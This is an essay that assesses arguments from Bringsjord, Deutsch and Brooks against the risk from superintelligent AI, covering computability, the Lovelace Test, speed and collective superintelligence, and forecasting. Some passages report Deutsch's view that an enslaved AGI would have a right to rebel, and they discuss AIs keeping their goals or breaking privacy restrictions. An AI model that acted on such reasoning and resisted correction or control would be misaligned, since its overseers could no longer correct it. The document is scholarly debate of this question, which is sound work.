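Chalmers responds to Bringsjord's main argument by saying that intelligence varies enormously within M2. If people are Turing-level machines, then mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein are all in that class, and Bringsjord gives no reason to think that Einstein was near the top of it.

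This answer is enough to defeat the main argument. The risk argument concerns machines that greatly outdo people at things like planning, persuasion and engineering, and nobody has shown that any of these requires solving the halting problem. Chess is an example of how little a machine's class reveals about its ability. A fixed algorithm could in principle play perfect chess by searching every line of play to the end, though no computer could finish the search. Every chess program is in the same class as that algorithm, M2, so programs went from losing to beginners to beating world champions without leaving that class.

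Chalmers also thinks an M2 machine might be able to produce an M3 machine. He says computability theory rules out only creation through the machine's internal resources and digital inputs and outputs. If nature contains processes that no Turing machine can compute, an M2 machine might observe them and send out ordinary computable instructions for building a device that uses them. Similarly, a robot can strike a match by following a program, although the program itself produces no heat. This answer is sound, but it depends on nature containing such processes, and there is no accepted evidence that it does.

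Chalmers replies that Bringsjord's commentary gives no argument that people are in M3, and that the Gödelian arguments Bringsjord has used elsewhere fail. He seems right about this too. If people were in M3, one might expect some sign of it, such as a reliable human method for answering halting questions that no program can answer. Nobody has such a method, and neither mathematicians nor computers have settled Goldbach's conjecture. People might still have the power and use only part of it, but Bringsjord needs positive evidence for so surprising a claim.

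Finally, Chalmers argues that if people are in M3, artificial systems could be too. If people are natural systems, then some natural process that goes beyond computation must support their intelligence, and engineers might use the same process in a machine. Bringsjord assumes that people create AI with only M2-level resources, but Chalmers sees little reason to accept this if the creators are in M3.

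Bringsjord can avoid this last objection, but only by giving up much of his case. In Mind Matters he says he is not a materialist. He thinks that mathematical objects are real but not physical, and he sides with Descartes on the mind. He also cites Gödel's view that the brain is probably a finite digital computer, and doubts that anyone has shown that a person is identical to their brain. If the part of a person that exceeds computation isn't physical, engineers cannot reproduce it by arranging matter. But his conclusion then depends on the claim that minds are not physical, which theorems about Turing machines cannot establish. Readers who think the brain does the thinking can accept every theorem Bringsjord relies on and still accept step 1.

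### The charge of fideism

In "Belief in The Singularity Is Fideistic", Bringsjord and his two co-authors ask what would justify believing in a singularity. Bringsjord no longer claims that one is impossible. The paper appeared in *Singularity Hypotheses* (2012), edited by Eden, Moor and colleagues, with replies by Vernor Vinge and Michael Anissimov.

Bringsjord and his coauthors define the singularity as the arrival, within a century, of machines vastly more intelligent than people. They compare it to the miracles of Christianity because both are momentous, unseen and distant in time, though they don't think the singularity would be supernatural. They distinguish three standards for believing in such events.

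- **Rationalism** requires a valid deductive argument. The strong form requires premises that are certain, the moderate form premises that are evident, and the weak form premises that are at least probable.
- **Empiricism** requires direct perception of the thing in question, perhaps with some deduction from what one perceives.
- **Fideism** allows belief with little or no evidence. Every argument the believer has contains at least one premise that is no more likely than not.

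The grades come from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm. He calls a proposition "counterbalanced" if there is no more reason to believe it than to disbelieve it. The higher grades, in ascending order, are probable, beyond reasonable doubt, evident and certain. If you are healthy and looking at a coffee cup in front of you, it is evident that the cup is there, but not quite certain, because you might be hallucinating. Bringsjord and his co-authors favour strong rationalism, so they think nobody should believe in a singularity without an outright proof.

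They then test the premises of Chalmers's argument, starting with the premise that people will create human-level AI. They say this premise is not certain, because it can be denied without contradiction. If people are infinite-time Turing machines, while AI and the process of creating it are limited to what an ordinary Turing machine can compute, then AI can never match people. They add that the premise is not beyond reasonable doubt, because one can reasonably doubt that human minds stay within that limit. They also deny that it is evident, because in 2012 a sharp toddler could outdo any computer in conversation.

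These steps show very little. If a premise can be denied consistently, it is not a truth of logic or mathematics, but the same holds for the claim that the sun will rise tomorrow. The point about reasonable doubt depends on the case for hypercomputing minds. The important question is therefore whether Chalmers's premises are probable. Bringsjord and his coauthors think they are not, because AI had made so little progress in the two thousand years since Aristotle's work on logic, but they concede that this "isn't much of an argument".

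### What would superhuman intelligence be?

A better argument from Bringsjord and his co-authors is that anyone who claims machines will probably exceed human intelligence should be able to say what the difference would be. They say they searched the writings of believers in the singularity and found no such account. They want one based on the functions that each kind of mind can compute, so greater speed would not count. They would not be impressed by aliens with computers fast enough to play perfect chess by searching every line, because people already know the algorithm. They also would not call a system ultraintelligent for coordinating every vehicle on the planet in real time.

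It is reasonable to ask what the difference is, but the answer need not be in terms of computable functions. Insisting on such an answer brings back the first paper's assumption that a real increase in intelligence means a move to a higher computational class. People can recognize that Einstein was a better physicist than they are without naming a function that he could compute and they could not.

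Vinge, the science-fiction writer and mathematician who gave the singularity its name, agrees in his reply in Eden and colleagues that the software of 2012 would not become superhuman just by running faster. But a machine that could pass Turing's test, in which a judge questions a computer and a person and tries to tell which is which, would have what he calls "weak superhumanity" if it were then run much faster. He calls it weak because he expects superhuman intelligence to involve much more than speed.

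Even the weak version would be enough for the risk argument. A machine that did a year of a good engineer's work in a day could transform an industry or a war, even if the engineer could eventually have done everything it did. Bringsjord's example of Proust shows that speed doesn't make a sentence better, but he also says in Mind Matters that how quickly a machine helps a military commander decide could determine who wins.

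The authors also say that believers tend to confuse intelligence with power, by which they mean access to information combined with fast processing. They describe machines connected to all the world's digital information that suddenly break through every privacy restriction and exploit what they find. Such machines might stop crimes before they happened by reading everyone's email. The authors accept that this is coherent and may even be likely. Their only objection is that it would involve no fundamentally new kind of function.

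That concession matters more for the risk argument than the objection does. A system that could override every restriction on the world's data and act on what it found would be dangerous whether or not it counted as superintelligent.

### Faith, or a forecast?

The authors conclude that believers in the singularity are fideists, but say this does not imply that the singularity won't happen. An earlier abstract of the paper, *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic* (2011), was blunter. In it, Bringsjord and Bringsjord said that facts anyone could observe, such as the toddler's superiority in conversation, counted against a singularity, and that nobody should take the belief seriously except as a religious view of the lowest order.

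A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *[LINK] Charlie Stross* doubted that Bringsjord knew what "fideist" meant, since he admitted that believers had arguments and set out to debunk them. The paper's definition does cover believers who have arguments, if all of those arguments contain a weak premise. But relying on a weak argument is different from believing without any argument, and calling both fideism hides the difference.

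A more serious problem is that the authors treat belief as all or nothing. Suppose that someone gives Chalmers's first premise a probability of 60 per cent, and gives each later premise the same probability if the stage before it has been reached. Every premise is then probable, so the argument passes the test for weak rationalism. But the probability that all three stages happen is

0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216

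or about 22 per cent. This person should not believe that a singularity will happen, but would be foolish to ignore it. Chalmers says that even a 1 per cent chance of a singularity in the next century would justify having at least a hundred people think hard about it. Warnings about superintelligence need only a chance of that sort, so they can be reasonable even if confident belief in a singularity is not.

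Vinge thinks pure rationalism is of little use outside mathematics. Scientists combine reasoning with experiments that can quickly disprove their ideas, but people who forecast technology can rarely run such experiments. They can instead plan for several scenarios and watch for signs of each. Vinge doesn't mind if some forecasters are partly fideists, because entrepreneurs' faith leads to innovations as well as failures.

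Anissimov, an advocate of the singularity hypothesis, focuses on the suggestion that people exceed Turing machines. He says the simplest reading of decades of cognitive science is that the brain is a massively parallel Turing machine. He sees the alternative as another attempt to treat humans as exceptional, like the old belief that they were separate from the animal kingdom. He also cites the Church–Turing thesis, which is that a Turing machine can compute anything an algorithm can.

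Anissimov's point about cognitive science has some force, but the thesis doesn't help him against Bringsjord, who denies that everything the mind does is algorithmic. Anissimov still needs the premise that intelligence consists of algorithms, which he supports mainly by saying that most cognitive scientists accept it.

### A milestone for programming

Bringsjord and his co-authors thought that if AI were really advancing, a computer should be able to take a standard mathematical specification of an arbitrary function from natural numbers to natural numbers and produce a program that computes it. They said that no machine in 2012 could do this even for the simple functions taught in introductory programming classes. Vinge was surprised by this claim and thought that the computers and software of the time could probably do it about as well as people.

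Current systems meet the introductory version. Given a one-line definition, a language model can write a program that finds the *n*th prime number or adds up the divisors of *n*, though it makes mistakes, as students do.

Taken literally, "arbitrary" sets a standard nobody could meet. There are more functions on the natural numbers than there are programs, so most functions have no program that computes them. Even when a program exists, we may not currently be able to identify it. Let *f*(*n*) be 1 for every *n* if Goldbach's conjecture is true, and 0 for every *n* if it is false. A one-line program computes *f*, either by always printing 1 or by always printing 0, but nobody knows which. The authors were comparing computers with novice programmers, so the fair reading is the less demanding one. On that reading, one of their two main pieces of evidence against human-level AI no longer holds.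 The other largely fails too, because no toddler now outdoes a language model in written conversation.

### The Lovelace Test

In 2001 Bringsjord, Paul Bello and the computer scientist David Ferrucci proposed a more demanding test, the Lovelace Test of machine creativity. It is named after Ada Lovelace, who wrote in 1843 that Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a design for a mechanical computer, could not originate anything and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. A machine passes the test if it meets three conditions.

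1. It produces some output, such as a story.
2. The output is not the result of a hardware fluke, and the machine can repeat the process that led to it.
3. The machine's designer, or somebody with the designer's knowledge and resources, cannot explain how it produced the output by appeal to its architecture, stored knowledge and basic functions.

In Mind Matters, Bringsjord gives a version of the test with two conditions. First, the machine must produce something remarkable that earlier work did not anticipate, just as he thinks nothing anticipated Proust's prose. Second, everyone who knows the system, including its designers, must examine it in detail and swear that they have no idea how it did this. He doesn't think any AI will ever pass if the judges may ask for something as rich as a full-length novel or new work at the frontier of mathematics.

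He says that AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat leading players of the board game Go, fails on both counts. He thinks that playing Go well takes no creativity, because a perfect strategy exists, and that the engineers knew what they were doing. But nobody has found the perfect strategy, and AlphaGo did not use it. The engineers knew how they had trained the program, but that is different from knowing why it would choose a particular move.

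Bringsjord makes a similar claim about neural networks. He says engineers know what is inside these so-called black boxes, because they set up the learning process and chose the data. If that counts as an explanation, no machine that people build and train could pass the test, and a machine's failure would not be evidence about its creativity. If an explanation has to trace a particular sentence through the network's workings, engineers often cannot give one for today's language models, and the condition becomes easy to meet.

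It is also odd to make creativity depend on what the designers can explain, because a machine could then stop being creative, without changing at all, once researchers understood it. If neuroscientists one day explained how Proust wrote, nobody would say he had turned out to be uncreative. Whether a work is remarkable and original is a better test of creativity than whether anyone can explain how it was produced.

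### Control without superintelligence

The interview came out in December 2022, but Bringsjord gives his age as 62, so he probably recorded it in 2020 or 2021, before ChatGPT. Language models can now do two tasks that he said machines couldn't. He said that a machine could "absolutely not" turn a single sentence into a coherent 500-word story. He also said it would have no chance with a puzzle in which Ryan has three apples, Jonathan has five, and the machine must say how many more they need to reach the seventh prime number, and why. (The seventh prime is 17, so they need nine.) This doesn't refute his argument about computational classes, because neither task was ever beyond an M2 machine, but it suggests that he underestimated what M2 machines can do.

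He also suggested that computers may be unable to work out what a sentence means when the context could be anything. He imagined somebody telling a language model how amazing it was that something so smart could fit into a box less than a foot square. The remark makes sense only to someone who can see the computer in the room. He conjectures that it may be possible to prove that no computer can solve this problem in general.

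Bringsjord doesn't conclude from this that AI is safe. He calls it "kooky" to give machines more and more control on the grounds that they are going to become godlike. He is glad that people in the military and intelligence services understand this and want verification first. Even with less powerful machines, he says he is "really concerned about giving the machine more and more control and power". A machine put in charge of weapons could do great harm even if it can't solve the halting problem or write like Proust.

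## Deutsch: a thinking machine would be a person, not a higher kind of mind

Unlike Bringsjord, David Deutsch argues that a human brain can compute exactly what a Turing machine can. In *David Deutsch*, a podcast interview with the software company Sana, he reasons that a brain can compute at least as much because a person can work through a Turing machine's steps by mental arithmetic, and that it can't compute more because no known kind of computer can. He concludes that people will one day write a program that thinks, and that it will be a person like us, perhaps with faster hardware.

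### Why some program must be able to think

Turing showed in 1936 that a single machine can do the work of every other Turing machine if it has the right program. Modern computers share this property, universality, which is why one laptop can play chess, edit photographs and forecast the weather. In 1985 Deutsch extended the idea to physics, arguing that a universal quantum computer could simulate any finite physical object as accurately as anyone likes. A brain is a physical object, so some program must reproduce everything it does, including thinking. In "Creative Blocks", which the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in abridged form, he adds that the computer must have "enough time and memory". He doubts that quantum effects explain what is special about brains, so an ordinary computer should be enough.

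Searle objected that people always compare the mind to their latest technology, once the steam engine and the telegraph and now the computer. Deutsch replies that universality follows from the known laws of physics, so it is not a metaphor. This answers the remark about metaphors, but not Searle's claim that a perfect simulation of digestion doesn't digest anything. Deutsch can answer that claim only if thinking is like arithmetic, because a computer that simulates adding two numbers does add them.

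Most people who warn about superintelligence agree that thinking machines are possible, and Chalmers's argument from the brain reaches that conclusion without Deutsch's physics. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a general case for this in *Special Behavior is Built out of Mundane Parts*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that phenomena that once seemed mysterious, such as the movement of living bodies, turned out to follow ordinary physical laws.

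### Conjecture and criticism

A program can be proved to exist before anyone knows how to write it. In 2012 Deutsch said that AGI research had made no progress in sixty years. He blamed the common belief that we get theories by generalizing from repeated experience, which he considers mistaken. Deutsch follows the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that people guess at explanations (conjecture) and then look for mistakes in their guesses (criticism). On this view, observations can show that a guess is bad, but people can't get good guesses from observations.

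The LessWrong discussion *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet* quotes an example from the full essay. Deutsch had seen thousands of calendars, and the year had always begun with 19, but he wasn't surprised when it began with 20. His explanation of how calendars work implied the pattern would break.

In *The Beginning of Infinity* he adds that a good explanation is hard to vary. The ancient Greeks said that winter comes because the goddess Demeter grieves while her daughter is in the underworld. A different goddess with a different grief would have explained winter equally well. The tilt of the Earth's axis also explains winter, but changing the details would ruin the explanation.

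Deutsch thinks all learning works this way. A child who watches somebody light a fire has to guess what each step is for, because copying the movements would fail as soon as the wood was different. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch (2019) argues that adjusting the probabilities of existing guesses can't be enough, because somebody has to think of the guesses first.

For this reason he regards today's AI as almost the opposite of AGI. A chess engine has a fixed goal and far too many lines of play to search them all. He says every improvement since Turing's first design in 1948 has come from narrowing the search to lines likely to reach that goal. An AGI could play for the most interesting position instead of a win, invent a new game, or refuse to play.

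Programmers also could not tell an AGI which explanations to produce for dark matter, the unseen matter that astronomers infer from its gravity. To list the acceptable answers, they would already need to have found the explanation.

One commenter on LessWrong objected that a program could generate guesses at random and check them against the data, so its makers wouldn't need to know the answer. Others replied that this would take impossibly long, and one compared it to defining sculpture as a search for a pleasing arrangement of atoms. The reply is fair, but it turns Deutsch's obstacle into a problem of efficiency, and training might help with that.

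Deutsch's own account of human origins also weakens his claim that training a network to predict human text must lead away from AGI. He thinks creativity evolved because it helped early people learn one another's skills, and that for hundreds of thousands of years they hardly used it to invent anything. Evolution therefore favoured accurate imitation, and the result was a mind that could also discover quantum physics. If selection for imitation could produce general creativity as a by-product, training a network to predict human text might do so too, though this doesn't show that it has.

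Deutsch also holds that nobody can define creativity, because a program built to fit the definition could never go beyond it. In *The Deutsch Files I*, an interview with the investor Naval Ravikant, he says that a system given only the standard axioms of arithmetic could never produce Gödel's theorem. But those axioms do prove a version of the theorem, coded as a statement about numbers. They don't explain why the theorem matters, though a program with a much larger stock of ideas might.

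### Universal explainers

Deutsch claims that people are universal explainers, able in principle to create any explanation that can be created. He argues that any computer with a universal set of basic operations can carry out the computations of any other, that a person with pencil and paper has such a set, and that thinking is computation. He concludes that people can think anything an AGI can, "subject only to limitations of speed or memory capacity", and he expects technology to remove those limits.

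He therefore rejects the fear that machines might surpass us as we surpass insects. In his view, a being either can create explanations or can't, and there are no serious levels in between. He tells Naval that artificial superintelligence cannot exist because there is nothing beyond explanation for it to reach.

But someone can carry out a computation without understanding it. Suppose an AGI discovers a new theory, and a woman works through the AGI's program step by step on paper. Like the man in Searle's Chinese room, she may finish without learning the theory, whatever the whole system understands. Deutsch himself tells Sana that brains, chess engines and language models are equivalent as hardware and differ only in their programs. Universal hardware therefore doesn't show that the human program can grasp every explanation.

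Deutsch also argues that to suppose part of nature is closed to human understanding is to believe in the supernatural, like believing that gods live on Mount Olympus. But something can obey ordinary laws and still be too complicated for a particular mind, as tax law is for a dog. Deutsch would answer that dogs don't create explanations, while people have come to understand many things they didn't evolve to understand. That record makes his claim plausible, but it doesn't prove that human understanding has no limit.

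Even if he is right, universality in principle says nothing about time, error rate or cost. A phone can perform a billion simple operations in a second. A person who did one operation a second by hand, without stopping to sleep, would need

1,000,000,000 seconds ≈ 32 years

to repeat that second of work. If she made one slip in every thousand steps, she would also make a million mistakes. With enough paper she can compute whatever the phone can, but nobody would use her to run a bank's payments.

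Deutsch can reply that she should use the phone. That works for arithmetic, but it helps less if the machine is a rival with its own plans.

"Creative Blocks" itself says one exceptionally creative person can be thousands of times as productive as most people. If minds of the same kind can differ that much, a machine could be thousands of times as productive as the best human scientists without being a higher kind of mind. A machine that outperformed people by that much in virtually all fields would meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence.

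### Fast minds and many minds

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguishes three forms a superintelligence might take. He wasn't replying to Deutsch, but the distinction shows how much of the risk argument still holds if Deutsch is right.

- **Speed superintelligence** can do everything a human intellect can do, but much faster.
- **Collective superintelligence** is a large number of smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing mind or organization across many general fields.
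- **Quality superintelligence** is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter.

Deutsch's argument from universality is aimed at the quality form. It leaves room for a program that thinks like a good engineer but 10,000 times as fast. In one day, that program would do 10,000 days of thinking:

10,000 ÷ 365 ≈ 27 years

The gap is even larger when the program is compared with a working engineer, because she sleeps and takes holidays. The program does 240,000 hours of thinking in a day, which would take her 120 years at 2,000 working hours a year.

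When his hosts at Sana suggest that an AGI might do decades of thinking in seconds, Deutsch agrees that faster hardware would bring faster progress, but he points out that some work can't be hurried. An astronomer who needs three years of data from a satellite must wait three years, however fast she thinks. This is true, and it would slow down a machine that needed experiments, but it would do much less to slow one that was writing software, proving theorems or planning.

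His other point is that people can have fast computers too. But a fast computer speeds up only the work that a person hands over to it. If a mathematician spends half her working time thinking in her own head, even an infinitely fast computer can only double her output. Deutsch himself says that language models let him write perhaps twice as fast.

To match a machine that thinks 10,000 times faster than they do, people would probably have to run their own minds on computers. Deutsch thinks digital immortality for humans may arrive before AGI. But if it arrived a year after such a machine, the machine would already have had the equivalent of 10,000 years to think.

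He is also unimpressed by the idea of a billion copies of one brilliant AGI. A copy needs a computer to run on, so an AGI that copied itself would have to share its property or buy more. He argues that people are economically valuable because they differ, and that an exact clone would only compete with the original for the same job, though he allows that two Deutsches "might be an advantage".

But identical workers can divide a task. Two equally skilled surgeons can treat twice as many patients as one. The copies also wouldn't stay identical for long. "Creative Blocks" says they would diverge through random choices and different experiences, and even describes a hypothetical rogue programmer who creates billions of AGIs. The cost of computers is a real limit, but the point about property assumes that the AGI, or whoever copies it, obeys the law.

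### Rights instead of control

Deutsch's reassurance therefore depends heavily on his view of values. He thinks goals are ideas like any others, and a thinker creates, criticizes and improves them while thinking. An AGI couldn't be tied to one goal as a chess engine is, because it must be able to consider any idea, including the idea that its goals are mistaken. Deutsch calls any such being a person, and he thinks it would be racist to deny it that status because its brain was silicon.

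Deutsch therefore considers programming a running AGI a form of education. In his view, fixing its values through rewards and punishments would be brainwashing, and keeping it in service would be slavery. He argues that an enslaved AGI would have a moral right to rebel, and that sooner or later some would rebel. He proposes giving AGIs full human rights and raising them as members of an open society.

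He accepts that AGIs could still be "very dangerous—exactly as humans are", and that some would be criminals. Courts could fine them, which would reduce their access to hardware. That might work against an AGI of roughly human ability, but a court would find it much harder to deal with a defendant who could do 27 years of thinking overnight.

Deutsch also denies that a highly creative machine could devote itself to something as pointless as making paperclips. He argues that the more narrowly anyone forces a mind towards one aim, the worse it becomes at overcoming unexpected difficulties. His evidence is that almost nothing improved for thousands of centuries in prehistory, which he thinks happened because early societies trained their children to dread anything new. He argues that a machine obsessed with paperclips would get stuck in the same way.

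Deutsch's claim conflicts with the orthogonality thesis, but his evidence is weak. By his account, the societies he cites suppressed new ideas of every kind, but a machine with a single final goal could welcome any new idea about how to achieve it. People can also be inventive while serving goals that others impose on them. During the Second World War, Andrei Tupolev and other imprisoned Soviet engineers designed a successful bomber.

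Deutsch may be right that an AGI could reconsider its goals, but this doesn't mean it would choose better ones. It might try to keep its present goals, which is one of Bostrom's convergent aims. Many intelligent people have continued to serve cruel causes after hearing excellent arguments against them.

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who takes the risk seriously, answers Deutsch by name. In a discussion on his blog, Häggström (2022) says he criticized Deutsch's position in his 2016 book *Here Be Dragons*. He calls the position very weak and thinks Deutsch is so seduced by his own abstractions that he forgets more practical matters. These remarks alone are not an argument against the position.

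Häggström gives a more useful answer to another question, from a reader who asked whether an aligned AGI, meaning one whose goals fit human interests, could think in every way a human can. He says it could, because otherwise it wouldn't be an AGI. On this view, alignment affects what the machine wants to do without limiting what it can think about. Similarly, a novelist who would never poison anybody can work out a poisoning in detail for a plot. Deutsch could still object that nobody has the right to choose another person's desires, but that is different from claiming that alignment cripples thought.

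According to the introduction to Deutsch's essay, several other contributors to *Possible Minds* would consider it dangerous to let an AGI think freely, though this general disagreement doesn't address his reasons. But Deutsch himself says that, without running an AGI, nobody can prove what it will never think, and he takes this unpredictability to be part of being a person. Someone who worries about step 5 of the risk argument could agree that an AGI is unpredictable in this way and treat that as a reason not to run it.

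### Prediction and prophecy

Deutsch also objects to AI forecasts in general. In *The Beginning of Infinity*, he uses "prediction" for a conclusion about the future that follows from a good explanation, and "prophecy" for a claim to know what nobody can yet know. Astronomers can predict an eclipse a century ahead because the motions of the Sun, Earth and Moon don't depend on anybody's future ideas. Nobody in 1900 could have predicted the course of the twentieth century in the same way, because it depended on nuclear physics and computers, which people hadn't thought of yet.

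Popper gave a logical reason for this limit. Anyone who could state today what scientists will discover in ten years would already have discovered it. Deutsch thinks AGI depends on such a discovery, so no one can predict when it will arrive or what it will lead people to do.

He is right that we can't predict the content of new ideas, but a warning doesn't always require that content. A beginner playing a grandmaster can expect to lose without foreseeing a single move. The warning needs only a reasonable chance that people will build such machines. Deutsch goes further and regards AGI as inevitable, though very hard and with no sign of being imminent, according to *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's summary of his Cambridge talk.

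Deutsch's ban on prophecy also applies to reassuring predictions. He told Naval that he couldn't take seriously any threat to civilization from AGIs, and that "it's to be hoped" the first ones will belong to our culture. But if nobody can foresee what new minds will think, he cannot know that they pose no threat. In "Creative Blocks" he says that a single idea may be all that separates us from AGI. If so, he cannot rule out that somebody will have it next year. He admits that ChatGPT surprised him, since he had thought chatbots that good were decades away.

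### Language models and quantum gravity

Deutsch is enthusiastic about language models as tools. After GPT-4 came out in 2023, he told Naval that he used ChatGPT many times a day, though he couldn't rely on its answers. But he said that it had no understanding at all, even of its own words. He had asked it for a picture of Socrates among his friends, in which the young Plato, a wrestler, was a little taller. It drew Plato bare-chested, and he was still bare-chested after several further requests to clothe him. Deutsch thought that even the worst human artist would have understood the request. Such failures are poor evidence about what later systems can do.

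In the same interview, he said that if language models prove the Riemann conjecture, a claim about prime numbers that mathematicians have tried to prove since 1859, "then I'm wrong". He couldn't easily dismiss such a proof as mere calculation, because he says in Naval's *The Deutsch Files III* that people create mathematical knowledge the same way as any other, by conjecture. The later discussion of whether machines can create new knowledge covers what AI systems have achieved in mathematics since then.

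In the Sana interview in September 2025, he said that language models were "going in a great direction", but one almost opposite to that of AGI. Asked what a sign of AGI would be, he said he would look for a book or paper rather than anything in a machine. It would explain what general intelligence is, so that programmers could write a program to match.

On September 24, 2025, Deutsch accepted a different kind of evidence. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was in Berlin to collect an award from the publisher Axel Springer. Telecom Live's *Would that be enough to convince you*, which credits Business Insider, reports that the publisher's Mathias Döpfner asked Altman about his favourite book, *The Beginning of Infinity*, then surprised him by bringing in Deutsch by live link from Oxford.

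Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI if…* quotes Altman asking Deutsch to imagine that a future GPT-8 worked out quantum gravity, the missing theory that would reconcile gravity with quantum physics. The model would still look like a language model, but it would also tell the story of how it did this, which problems it was thinking about and why it had chosen to work on them. Altman asked whether this would count as AGI, and Deutsch answered, "I think it would, yes," according to SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*.

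Windows Central objects that a model might solve quantum gravity and still lack ability in other fields. That objection is fair on the usual definition of AGI, but Deutsch defines it differently. If the ability to create explanations has no levels, one genuine case is enough to show that a machine has it. SlashGear goes too far in treating the test as a sign of consciousness, since the exchange it quotes doesn't mention consciousness. Deutsch told Sana that nobody can tell how consciousness relates to general intelligence until there is a theory of general intelligence.

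In a later comment on the test, reported in The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, Deutsch emphasizes the story more than the physics. He says human thinking is mainly about choosing motivations, not turning them into actions. This fits his view that a person sets their own goals, but it makes the test harder to apply. A language model can produce a plausible story about why it chose a problem, whether or not the story is true, so researchers would have to check the story against what happened inside the model.

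The test would also be a very late warning sign, because a machine that passed it would already have solved a problem that physicists have failed to solve for about a century.

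## Brooks: forecasters mistake narrow performance for general ability

Rodney Brooks argues from his experience building and selling robots, and from how long it took to make them work, whereas Searle, Bringsjord and Deutsch each argue from a principle about minds. Brooks says nobody knows whether AGI can exist. He hopes it can, and that hope drew him into robotics, but he thinks the people who fear AGI badly misjudge how far away it is.

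### The Roomba and the branch

In *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), which the website Robohub reprinted from his company's blog, Brooks told people who feared malevolent AI to relax. He thought it was a mistake to worry about anyone developing such AI "anytime in the next few hundred years".

His main example is the Roomba vacuum cleaner. He suggested that it had perhaps more volition than any other robot then in use, since most of the others repeated one motion or had a human operator. A Roomba comes out on schedule, finds its way around rearranged furniture, and backs away from stairs. When its sensors pick up dirt rattling in the airflow, it circles the spot until the rattling dies down. But it doesn't know that houses or humans exist. It treats a person as an obstacle, whereas dogs and even sheep recognize people as a special kind of thing.

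Deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, had recently become good at sorting images and at predicting faults in jet engines. Brooks listed what it still failed to give a machine:

- a grasp of what a cat is, including that cats are more like dogs than like salamanders
- any intent, overall goals or wants
- the ability to explain how it knows something
- a sense of what its knowledge implies and when the knowledge applies
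- the ability to work out what would follow if the knowledge were false

Brooks argued that a malevolent machine would need all of these, and would also have to understand people well enough to outwit them and have hands or other tools better than theirs. Russell and MIRI deny that a dangerous machine must be malevolent, but Brooks's point about timing could still hold if a machine with the skills to be dangerous were also centuries away.

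Brooks used aircraft to show how slowly such skills arrive. People had been flying winged machines for over a century before Russ Tedrake's group at MIT got one to land on a branch, as birds do. Faster computers helped, but the engineers first had to work out the mathematics of a stalling wing. Brooks expected minds to be much harder. He said he might start to believe the human cortex could be simulated once somebody showed him a simulated worm that did everything a worm does.

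Language models fit this comparison badly. Nobody had worked out the equations of conversation before machines could converse. Researchers needed a new network design, the transformer, which a team at Google published in 2017, but much of the improvement since then has come from more data and computing power. Brooks's 2025 *Parallels between Generative AI and Humanoid Robots* compares the process to buying a random horse and training it, rather than engineering a fast car. If people can produce an ability they don't understand, their lack of understanding is weaker evidence that the ability is far off.

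The same goes for a suggestion Brooks made in 2018, in *Steps Toward Super Intelligence I, How We Got Here*, that people may fall below the threshold of intelligence needed to understand or build a mind at their own level. Evolution, Chalmers's example, produced human minds without any such understanding.

### Seven errors

In September 2017 Brooks put the exaggerated hopes and fears about AI down to a few common mistakes. He described them in *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI* (2017) on his blog, and MIT Technology Review published an edited version the next month. The seven are:

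1. overestimating a technology's effects in the short run and underestimating them in the long run
2. imagining a future technology as magic, with no limits
3. taking performance at one task for general competence
4. using "suitcase words", which carry many meanings at once
5. assuming that exponential growth will continue
6. picturing a future just like the present except for one new machine, as Hollywood does
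7. expecting new technology to spread quickly

The third mistake, inferring general competence from a single performance, is central to Brooks's case. If a stranger in a foreign city gives clear directions, a visitor can reasonably assume that she also knows how to pay on the bus. Similarly, a man who says that a photograph shows people playing Frisbee in a park surely knows roughly how far a Frisbee flies and whether people can eat one. An image-labelling program of 2017 could produce the same caption but could do nothing except label images. It matched the man's performance but lacked the general competence that normally lies behind it.

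*Rodney Brooks' Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence* applies this argument to language models. People who speak fluently can usually reason too, so listeners assume the same of a fluent machine. Brooks insists that language models "cannot reason at all".

His warning is most useful when the evidence is a single task. Today's chatbots can caption the photograph, answer the Frisbee questions and write a program that simulates the throw, so observers can see these abilities directly and don't have to infer them from the caption. Researchers have also tried to test the separate question of whether the machine understands what it is doing. The warning applies to failures too. If human patterns of ability don't carry over to machines, a mistake that would be shocking in a person may reveal little about what a machine can do. For example, a language model may miscount the letters in a word and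 then write a correct program for counting them.

Good and Chalmers didn't make this mistake, because they never argued from the success of an existing program. MIRI made a similar point in 2015, saying that nobody was asking "whether a conspiracy of roombas and chatterbots could take over the world".

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, used the term "suitcase word" for a word that carries many meanings. "Learning" is an example, since learning to use chopsticks is very different from learning a tune or learning the way around a city. When people read that a machine has learned something, they picture a person learning it. But in 2017 engineers had to prepare special data, write special code and design a new learning structure for each problem. Brooks adds that a human player can adapt to a small change in a game's rules, but Deep Blue and AlphaGo could not have. One language model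 can now translate, summarize and program, so engineers no longer have to start afresh for every task, but the word "learning" can still mislead. "Intelligence" may be a suitcase word too, and if so it is unclear what having much more of it would mean.

To illustrate the error of treating future technology as magic, Brooks imagines handing Isaac Newton an iPhone. It glows, plays church music and shows him his own annotated copy of the *Principia*. Newton couldn't explain how it worked, so he couldn't tell what it was unable to do. He might think it would shine forever without recharging or could turn lead into gold. Brooks says people who warn about AGI are in the same position. When he objects, they tell him he doesn't understand how powerful AGI will be, and he replies that this is not an argument.

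Brooks is right to reject that answer, because no evidence could count against the claim that a machine can do anything. But the risk argument only needs a machine whose limits are well above ours. Newton might have believed that the phone could do alchemy, but his ignorance might equally have made him refuse to believe that it could carry his voice to China. In the same essay, Brooks quotes Arthur C. Clarke's rule that a distinguished elderly scientist who calls something impossible is very probably wrong, and admits that he should perhaps be wary of it himself.

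For the error about exponentials he uses a chart that he once showed to sponsors of his laboratory. In 2002, $400 bought an iPod with 10 gigabytes of storage, and by 2007 it bought 160. If storage had then doubled every year, the 2017 model would have held

160 × 2¹⁰ ≈ 160,000 gigabytes.

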